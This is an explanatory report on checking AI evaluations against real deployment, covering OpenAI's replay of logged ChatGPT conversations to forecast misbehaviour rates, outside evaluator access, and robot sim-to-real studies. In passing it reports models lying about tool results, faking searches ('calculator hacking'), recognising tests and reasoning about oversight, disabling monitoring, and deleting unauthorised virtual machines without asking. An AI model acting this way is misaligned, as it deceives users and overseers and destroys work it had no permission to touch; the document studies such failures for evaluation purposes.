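Anthropic's pilot gave outside groups access to proportions measured from real use. The groups chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic reviewed their work only for privacy, confidentiality, accuracy and information that could help people misuse Claude. It withheld or edited less than 5% of the clusters in each study, mainly those describing how users had bypassed its safeguards. But the groups depended on Claude's reading of the conversations, which they could not check.

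Some evaluators have more direct access to the models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning text. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to what its own employees have. Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

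Such access lets evaluators see more than they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. If an evaluator validated a test environment against a company's private logs on similar terms, other researchers might learn that the environment agreed with the logs but be unable to check the graders, the sample or the calculation.

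## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

A developer can also test a new model by having it write the next reply in real, logged conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this deployment simulation. They used it to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then measured how often those models did after release.

Three members of the team described a precursor in December 2025, in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), that work could predict whether a behaviour was about to become far more common. In the 2026 study, the team also tried to predict how often each behaviour would occur, which is harder.

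### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting that resembles the real ChatGPT system.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
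4. The team fixes a grader for each tracked behaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

If a grader flags 30 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 15 failures per 100,000. The same grader also measures the failure rate in deployment, so a grader that misses half of all failures would halve both numbers, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

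The user never sees the new reply, so the test misses anything the reply would have caused, such as a customer losing patience with a curt answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but gave no figures.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before answering. The team tracked 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

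The sample came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Like Anthropic's samples, it excluded business accounts and API customers. It also left out temporary chats, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure accuracy by what they call the symmetric multiplicative error:

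error = the larger of (forecast ÷ real rate) and (real rate ÷ forecast)

If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2×. Expressing error as a ratio avoids the choice of denominator that complicates ISO's percentage limits. The team also adds half a case to each count so that it never divides by zero.

The median error was 1.5×, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the study. The errors for individual behaviours varied widely, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show (rates per 100,000 replies):

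| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The forecast was for a large fall in the rate of this behavior, but the rate tripled.

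Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model release, forecast and real rates correlated at r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. As with Bland and Altman's breathing meters, r is high partly because the values vary widely, here from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give an r of about 0.88 for the simulation. Assuming that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level would have given 0.87.

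### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which behaviours will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both cover the same nine kinds of forbidden content, which gives 27 cases across three releases.

In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). The Decoder, a news site, reported the 92% without mentioning that it covers only large changes. In the other 14 cases, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

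Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremism. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so the prompts predicted no change, and the team counted this as wrong each time. This is fair, because a test that every model passes can't show a change. But without extremism, the replayed conversations score 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10, and a two-case difference could easily be luck.

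Nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. The size of the predicted change offers some guidance, but the simulation predicted a sixfold fall in calculator hacking. A developer therefore can't assume that 92% of a new set of forecasts will have the right direction of change.

### The forecast that nothing changes

The team also compared the simulation's predictions with the assumption that every rate would stay the same. Similarly, a simulator of a new car should at least be more accurate than assuming the car drives like the old one.

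For this test, Williams and colleagues used a standard score for probability forecasts, the negative log-likelihood:

score = −[real rate × ln(forecast) + (1 − real rate) × ln(1 − forecast)]

A lower score is better. When events are rare, the penalty for being wrong by a given factor is proportional to the real rate. A 2× error on fabricated facts therefore carries about 70 times the penalty of a 2× error in the same direction on extremism, which occurred in 4.6 of 100,000 replies.

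The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The data do not support the team's main hypothesis that the simulation would score better (p = 0.66).

Three behaviours largely determined this average. The simulation did much worse than the no-change forecast on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. It did better on lying about tools, by nearly as much as it did worse on fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average, but removing a behaviour after seeing the result would not be a fair test. Because so few behaviours strongly affect the average, one more release could change which method has the better average.

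The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues suggest that the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when rates have changed little. Splitting the behaviours this way also favours the simulation in the first group, because the no-change forecast is necessarily wrong by at least 1.5× for every behaviour in it.

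The simulation may still be more useful than this result suggests, because it correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, and the no-change forecast can never predict an increase. A developer who wants to catch such increases may find a few false alarms acceptable.

### Forecasts revised after release

The team registered its forecasts and statistical tests in advance so that nobody could adjust them to fit the outcome. This is close to Kutluay's rule of writing the criteria before building the model. But the team then changed the forecasts once and corrected the analysis later:

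| Version | Better than no change | p | Better than difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March 2026 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Amended forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say the first version came before the release, although OpenAI's system card is dated 5 March. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the traffic used for the check began on 12 March.

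In April the team made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts. The model was already in use, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts were therefore blind in a sense, though they came too late to inform a release decision in March. The change did not improve every forecast. For harassment, the actual rate was 63.4 per 100,000, and the forecast in OpenAI's system card, 46.6, was closer than the amended forecast of 36.5.

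After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. It had calculated the difficult-prompt forecasts wrongly, which made them look worse. It had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse. Both corrections made the team's own method compare less favorably, and the team deserves credit for publishing all three versions.

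The corrected p-value of 0.047 comes from a sign-flip test. If neither method were better, the difference between their scores for each behaviour would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of signs for the nine behaviours. In 24 of them, the simulation's average advantage is at least as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 24 ÷ 512.

That is just below the usual limit of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation. A p-value has its usual meaning only if researchers choose their analysis before they see the data. Once they know the outcome, it can influence which numbers they recheck and when they stop, even if every correction is right. The March forecasts, the only ones made around the time of release, gave p = 0.13.

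The rival forecasts were also easy to beat. The team converted failure rates on difficult prompts into deployment rates by fitting a line for each behaviour to data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the non-violent crime prompts, so the forecast was 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

### Environment and conversation mix

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real ChatGPT system, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on real conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The error is then a product of two ratios:

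forecast ÷ real rate = (own-traffic rate ÷ real rate) × (forecast ÷ own-traffic rate)

The "own-traffic rate" is the rate in that extra replay. The first ratio measures the effect of the environment, because both of its rates come from the same model and the same conversations. The second measures the effect of the conversation mix, because its two rates differ only in the source of the conversations.

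Suppose GPT-5.4 shows a behaviour 40 times per 100,000 replies in deployment, 20 times when replayed on its own traffic and 30 times when replayed on GPT-5.2's. The environment ratio is 20/40, or 0.5, the mix ratio is 30/20, or 1.5, and their product is 0.75. The forecast of 30 looks fairly accurate only because the two errors partly cancel, as they did in the truck's stopping distance.

Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic is like simulating the car that engineers measured, using the steering they recorded, so differences in steering can't explain a mismatch between the simulation and the measurements. Replaying it on GPT-5.2's traffic is like simulating a new car with steering recorded in the old one. The people who talk to GPT-5.4 also respond to its earlier replies, so the mix ratio includes some of the feedback that a single-reply test leaves out.

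Williams and colleagues found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5×. If the conversation mix accounts for a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21× error for calculator hacking, the environment must account for a factor of at least about 8 (21 ÷ 2.5). The team suspects that the cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, and has since changed this.

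That is fairly good news for the method, because a developer can fix its own software but can't control what people will ask. Still, a developer that sees a large forecast change can't be sure whether the model or the software caused it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one remedy. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company replayed GPT-5.5's traffic through both models and compared the two simulated rates. The error cancels if the environment halves the rate for both models, but not if it affects them differently. For example, a faulty browser in the replay would distort the results more for a model that browses more often.

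OpenAI reported four statistically significant changes, including a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Among 20 behaviours that had not changed, such a test would flag two on average, so one or two of the four may be false alarms.

### Variation within one deployment

Engineers judge a simulator against the run-to-run scatter of the test car. For the ChatGPT comparison, part of the scatter comes from counting rare events. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives a formula for how far a simulated rate can differ from a real one by chance. In 90% of cases, the factor between them should be less than:

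exp(1.645 × √(1 ÷ simulated cases + 1 ÷ real cases))

The range of errors expected from chance extends to a factor of about 2.1 with 10 cases on each side, and about 1.08 with 1,000. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was 1.2× for forbidden content, and most errors were small enough to be due to chance. For deception and similar behaviours, the median was 1.5×, and several errors were too large to be due to chance.

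Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was well outside the range. If the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 came from about 200,000 replies, it was based on only three cases, whereas the real rate would have produced about 70.

Real rates also drift while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that, for a typical behaviour, the variation within one deployment was larger than the change from one model to the next. This helps explain why the no-change forecast was so hard to beat. For the behaviours that changed most, the change between models was larger than the variation within a deployment.

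These weekly differences reflect more than run-to-run scatter. A test driver repeats the same manoeuvre in the same car, but ChatGPT's users ask different things each week, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during the deployments. Anyone judging a forecast therefore needs to know which weeks the real rate covers. For GPT-5.4, the team decided in advance to use the second and third weeks after release.

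The team sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use. It now thinks the most recent traffic would probably have given better forecasts.

### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

Rates are useful only for behaviours that someone has thought to track. The audit in the third step is meant to find the others. So far it has found one, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues say the audit would have found it before release.

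This is weak evidence because the team already knew about the behaviour when it ran the audit. The behaviour was also the most common form of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, so it should have been easy to find. Still, the older model whose conversations the team replayed had not shown it, so a replay can reveal faults that are absent from the original logs.

For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and an audit of real traffic found none. The prediction assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. Inserting known failures into the traffic would test this assumption.

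### Whether the model can recognise the replay

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues compared real traffic, replayed traffic and conventional tests on three measures, all with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the model.

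| Measure | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming | Programming tests (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Mentions being tested for good behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious clues in conventional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. In real use, it mistook about one in 19 conversations for a test, often because a user was trying out the model or asking for homework help.

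The result in the first row is expected, because GPT-5.2 was answering conversations that real people had had with GPT-5.2, so everything before the last reply was genuine. The comparison shows that the replay environment adds few clues of its own, but it doesn't cover a much newer model reading conversations with an older one, whose style the newer model might recognise as out of date.

The replay also gave somewhat lower rates than real use. Remarks about being tested, for example, were 2.6 times as common in real use as in the replay. One reply in an online discussion of the paper attributes the difference to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that changed after the model last looked at it. Such events can make a model suspect a test even in real use, so if they happen less often in the replay, it would prompt fewer of these remarks.

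The 26.8% average for the scheming tests depends heavily on one test, which checked whether the model would sabotage safety research and supplied more than half of the sample. The model mentioned being tested in 43.7% of runs of that test, but never mentioned it in eight of the other 14 tests. A developer therefore can't use the average for conventional tests to estimate how obvious a particular test is.

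### Simulating the tools

A chat reply often depends only on the conversation, but a coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. Each result affects what the agent does next, so the developer has to provide those results to replay the task.

Connecting the new model to the real tools during the replay would often give the wrong results, because files and websites have changed since the original conversation. It could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict, and do so thousands of times. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a case from the company's own use in which someone authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

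Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' responses. They gave it four aids:

- the original run, so that the same command could get the same result, including a temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run harmless commands
- a database of real tool responses from other conversations
- permission to read from network services but not to change anything

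They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

This shows only that one judge, GPT-5.4, could not tell them apart. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it used GPT-5.6 Sol itself as the judge, which chose the simulated continuation 42% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable because both the judge and the tested model changed, but the simulator clearly doesn't always score near 50%.

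A simulation can look real without producing the right behaviour. A simulated server could be convincing and still grant access more readily than the real one, so the agent would never face the obstacle that prompts it to misbehave. The replay of GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks is better evidence because it compares rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI describes the simulated and real rates as just about within the error bars.

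The simulation then predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling monitoring, more often than GPT-5.5. According to the system card, OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the new model. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found about half as many serious flags as for Sol. These results concern use by OpenAI's own staff, and the company warns that outside customers may use the agents differently.

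### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to older ChatGPT models if they agreed to share their conversations.

The team replayed 100,000 of these chats through each of three newer models. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which would show a given behaviour less often. Guessing would be right in 50%, so the replays are too unreliable for choosing between two similar models.

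Graders of deceptive behaviour normally read the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see. When graders worked without it, the average error for those behaviours rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, though the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. If the forecast from WildChat is 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. An evaluator could use these forecasts to separate common failures from rare ones, but they would be of little use for checking whether a failure rate is below a release limit.

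The forecasts were worst for six behaviours that tend to occur when a model uses tools or works on longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for other behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include those six, so they presumably averaged the two figures differently. It is still plausible that the forecasts were worse for these six, since about two thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

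They also replayed 10,000 chats through 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. The resulting ranking almost exactly matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, for the 11 models that both covered. Both rankings come from tests, and only the companies could check either one against real use.

### Later forecasts and outside checks

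The method depends on someone completing the fifth step. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through it and published the forecast rates. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi judged the results roughly even overall, with more overconfident answers but fewer invented tool results. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI then changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with the rates it measured later. OpenAI promised to prioritize such comparisons in future.

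A vehicle engineer who had improved a simulator would rerun the old manoeuvres and compare the results with the test car's again. OpenAI could do the same by keeping the original conversations and graders, or by running the old and new versions side by side for one release, if its privacy rules let it keep the data long enough.

No outside group seems to have repeated the study with private traffic. OpenAI designed the method, supplied the data, built the graders and checked the forecasts, all for its own models. Other developers could repeat the study with their own models. An outside evaluator with access to the logs could also hold a copy of OpenAI's forecasts before a release, check a sample of the graders' decisions and calculate the errors independently.

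## Comparing robots in simulation and on real hardware

Robots are the AI systems most like test cars, because researchers can run one in a simulator and then repeat the task on real hardware. They test the robot's policy, the program that uses camera images, and often an instruction such as "put the marker in the cup", to decide how the robot moves. A team usually runs several policies on the same tasks in simulation and in reality, then compares the two sets of success rates.

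These are closed-loop tests, since each of the robot's movements changes what its camera shows next. Comparing success rates avoids the problem Salaani and colleagues had with their truck simulation, whose simulated driver would have had to steer exactly like the human driver. But a policy can succeed 60% of the time both in simulation and on real hardware and fail for different reasons in each.

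### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation policies for a small wheeled robot that had to drive to a given point. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a lab in three layouts, scanned each one with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat, the simulator used in a 2019 navigation contest. Each policy drove five routes through each layout three times, for a total of 405 runs on the robot and 405 in simulation. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its target.

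With the contest's settings, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of only 0.18. Almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely. One cause was that Habitat let a robot that drove into a wall slide along it, whereas the real robot stopped. Some policies had learned to get around obstacles by sliding. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line from start to end, so the robot got credit for a shortcut through the wall.

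Kadian and colleagues then tested the simulator with sliding on and off, using eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements for each. The correlation was highest, at 0.84, with sliding off and no random error. They also used a score from 0 to 1 that rewards short routes as well as success. By that score, the contest settings had put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order, and the new settings put 5.

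The 0.84 is a calibration result, because the team chose the settings that best fitted the nine policies and real runs used to compute it. Turning off sliding is easy to defend, since the real robot doesn't slide, but turning off the random error is harder, because real robots do move imprecisely and the team suspected that its model of the error was wrong. Only new runs on the robot, preferably with other policies in another room, could show whether the new settings work elsewhere.

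### Why training finds a simulator's errors

Training adjusts a policy to raise its score in the simulator, whether the score comes from good driving or from a fault in the simulator. Suppose a robot can drive round an obstacle, which works 90% of the time in simulation and in reality, or slide along it, which works 99% of the time in simulation and never in reality. Training will favour sliding. The fault might affect only one run in a hundred if the robot moved at random, and engineers could easily overlook it, but after training it could affect most runs.

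Kadian and colleagues mention earlier cases, including simulated creatures that evolved to be tall and fall over instead of learning to walk. Their own results also fit this explanation. Three of the nine policies had trained with sliding on. Under the contest settings, their average score for reaching the goal by a short route fell from 0.77 in simulation to 0.61 in reality. The other six policies' average fell half as much, from 0.63 to 0.55. But those six had also trained with random error in their movements, which may have made them more robust, so sliding may not explain the whole difference.

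Choosing among finished policies by their simulator scores produces a milder version of the same effect. Suppose ten policies are equally good in reality, and the simulator's errors scatter their scores around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the highest score will be about 8 points too high. A developer who tests ten versions of an agent in one environment and releases the highest scorer should therefore expect it to do worse in deployment than in the test.

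Unlike a steering robot in a test car, a customer-support agent that trains with simulated customers can exploit the simulator in this way. If those customers always calm down after an apology, the agent will learn to apologise a lot, and its test score will rise whether or not real customers are satisfied.

### Counting mistakes in a ranking

Most later studies test policies that learned from recordings of real robots, so the policies have had little or no chance to exploit the simulator. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for two common robots with arms. They wanted policies to rank in the same order in simulation as in reality, but did not try to reproduce real success rates.

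The Pearson correlation is an imperfect measure of this. It penalises a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the scores don't follow a straight line, and it can change a lot through chance when the policies are about equally good. Li and colleagues therefore added a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they find every other policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and take the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. They then average over all policies:

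rank violation = sum of each policy's largest wrongly ordered difference ÷ number of policies

Swapping two policies that are almost equally good adds little to the total, while ranking a poor policy above an excellent one adds a lot. Here is an invented example:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Largest wrongly ordered difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
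| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The simulator ranks C above B, although B is better by 0.05 on real hardware. The rank violation is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05) ÷ 3, or 0.033, and r is 0.91. Both numbers look very good even though every simulated rate is at least 0.20 too low.

### Matching what the robot sees

Li and colleagues improved the movement and appearance of their simulated robots. To correct the movement, they replayed commands recorded on a real arm and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed the recorded path. In a task of picking up a drink can, the rank violation was 0.031 with these joint settings, compared with 0.070 and 0.100 with two less accurate sets.

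Li and colleagues made the simulation look more realistic by putting a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copying real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. In tests with drawers, these changes together cut the average gap between simulated and real success rates from 27 to 14 percentage points. Changing the background and the drawer but not the arm made the ranking of policies worse than changing nothing. They suspect that policies do badly when parts of the picture don't match.

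Across six policies and three tasks, SIMPLER had an average r of 0.92 and an average rank violation of 0.056. However, three of the six policies were the same model at the beginning of its training, 15% of the way through and at the end. Almost any simulator should score a trained policy above an untrained one, and such a wide range of ability also raises r.

The team also made a prediction in simulation and then tested it on the real arm, which is more convincing. In simulation, changing the arm's colours affected a policy called Octo-Base more than another policy. Octo-Base never succeeded with the original colours but succeeded 29% of the time with one corrected version. When the team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, the change again affected Octo-Base more.

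In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of appearance and physics separately. When they showed a policy real camera images but made the real arm follow the simulator's calculated movements, the policy's performance did not drop. When they showed it simulated images while the real arm moved normally, performance fell by about 25%. This suggests that the main problem was the images. The experiment covered only one policy and three tasks, but changing one part at a time is a good way to locate an error. Evaluators of software agents could do the same by combining real customer messages with simulated tools.

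PolaRiS builds its simulated scenes from a few minutes of video. To reduce the effect of the remaining visual differences between simulation and reality, Jain and colleagues gave every policy extra training that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. They compared the simulated and real performance of five policies in six settings, with 20 real runs of each policy in each setting. The preprint reports an average correlation (r) of 0.9 between simulated and real results. The published version, *POLARIS* by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, gives 0.83, probably because it resamples the runs to allow for chance.

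Because of the extra training, the policy in the simulator is not quite the same as the one on the real robot. This is a bit like comparing a test car with a simulation of the same car on different tyres. The ranking of the policies can stay the same if the training helps them all about equally, but even after the training, one of the five did much worse in simulation relative to its real performance than the others. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the match with actual success rates could be much better.

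### Accurate rankings with inaccurate success rates

In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared policies in simulation and on real hardware without training them further for the simulator. Their system builds a simulated scene from a single video, but they corrected object positions by hand for this comparison. They ran five general-purpose policies on four easier tasks. On three harder tasks, they ran three policies trained on 50 real demonstrations of each task. Each policy attempted each task 25 times in simulation and 25 times on real hardware.

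The average r was 0.911 and the average rank violation 0.018. The team published the success rates themselves, from which one can calculate the average gap between simulation and reality:

| Task | Policies | r | Rank violation | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker in Cup | 5 | 0.995 | 0.008 | 2 |
| Serve Fruits | 5 | 0.960 | 0.016 | 8 |
| Clear Table | 5 | 0.810 | 0.016 | 10 |
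| Cup in Bowl | 5 | 0.907 | 0.016 | 15 |
| Throw Away Trash | 3 | 0.910 | 0.067 | 21 |
| Store Marker | 3 | 0.915 | 0.000 | 39 |
| Stack Dishware | 3 | 0.883 | 0.000 | 47 |

The average r is 0.92 for the four easier tasks and 0.90 for the three harder ones, but the average gap is 9 points for the easier tasks and 36 for the harder ones. In Stack Dishware, one policy succeeded in every real run but in only 34% of the simulated ones, even though the rank violation for that task is zero.

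The harder tasks have several steps, such as opening a drawer, picking up a marker, putting it inside and closing the drawer. If each of four steps succeeds 80% as often in simulation as in reality, the whole task succeeds only 0.8⁴, or 41%, as often. The policies had also trained on these tasks in reality, so they may have come to depend on visual details that the simulated scene lacked.

Ranawaka and colleagues raised the average r on the harder tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 by starting simulated runs partway through, for example with the drawer already open. But they compared these shortened runs with complete runs on the real robot. Starting partway through makes the task easier, which partly offsets a simulator that makes it too difficult, so the better agreement doesn't show that the simulator became more realistic. The shortened runs are more useful for finding which step causes a policy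 to fail.

### Other policies and other conditions

A simulator that ranks one group of policies accurately may rank another group badly. *AutoEval* (2025), which presents a system for automatically testing real robots, found that SIMPLER's results matched real-world results well for some tasks, such as opening a drawer. But the Open-π0 policy did very badly at putting an eggplant in a sink in simulation, although it often succeeded on the real robot. Differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others, so an evaluator cannot apply the same correction to all of them.

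*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five newer policies and nine tabletop tasks. (VLA stands for vision-language-action, a type of policy that turns images and instructions into movements.) The researchers varied the lighting and picture quality, the layout of objects, the wording of the instructions and the objects themselves. They made 1,115 real runs and 11,800 simulated ones, with these average results:

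| Simulator | r | Rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after extra training of the policies | 0.878 | 0.015 |

SIMPLER's r was less than half the value Li and colleagues had found with older policies and other tasks. The results also differed greatly between conditions, which the averages don't show. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real tests when the wording of the instructions changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the lighting and picture quality changed. The real ranking also varied between conditions. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 came first under visual changes and fourth under changes in wording, although some of this may be chance, since each policy made only five real runs per task and condition.

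The study also compared what made the policies fail. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by a changed layout. REALM reproduced this order, while VLA-Arena exaggerated the effect of layout. This check is useful because a simulator that gets the causes of failure right is less likely to have produced a correct ranking by luck.

The improvement from extra training in REALM is weaker evidence because the researchers chose REALM for agreeing best with the real runs, then measured the improvement against those same runs. They also trained the policies on simulated versions of the test tasks, and they warn that too much extra training makes policies memorise fixed movements, which hides how well they cope with change.

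PolaRiS depends heavily on this kind of training. When Ranawaka and colleagues ran their policies in PolaRiS without it, the average r was only about 0.31 over six tasks. On the seventh, every policy failed every simulated run, so r could not be calculated. In the Cup in Bowl task, the policy that performed worst on the real robot ranked first in simulation. This was a harsh test of PolaRiS, since it omitted training that Jain and colleagues say is necessary and was run by the developers of a competing system.

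The type of training data matters even more. In Store Marker, Ranawaka and colleagues trained three versions of π0.5, a general-purpose policy from the company Physical Intelligence:

| Training demonstrations | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 60% | 20% |
| Real | 20% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 92% |

The simulator ranks the first two versions in the wrong order. When three corresponding versions of an older policy, π0, are included, r across all six versions is 0.31, compared with 0.915 for the three policies trained on real demonstrations in the main comparison. A two-armed robot trained only in simulation threw away trash in 97% of simulated runs and in none of the real ones. These policies may have learned to depend on the simulator's appearance rather than on faults in its physics, but in both cases success in simulation was a poor predictor of success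 in reality. SimFoundry's domain of validity therefore has to include how a policy was trained as well as the tasks it performs.

### Correlations from a handful of policies

Even a correlation of 0.92 is weak evidence when it comes from six policies. To calculate a confidence interval, statisticians first convert r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

For n policies, the 95% interval on this scale is:

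z ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)

SIMPLER's average r, 0.924 before rounding, gives z = 1.62. With six policies, the 95% confidence limits for z are 0.48 and 2.75, which convert back to r values of 0.45 and 0.99, so the true relationship could be anywhere from fairly weak to almost perfect. Averaging over three tasks narrows this interval somewhat, but less than three separate experiments would, because every task used the same policies.

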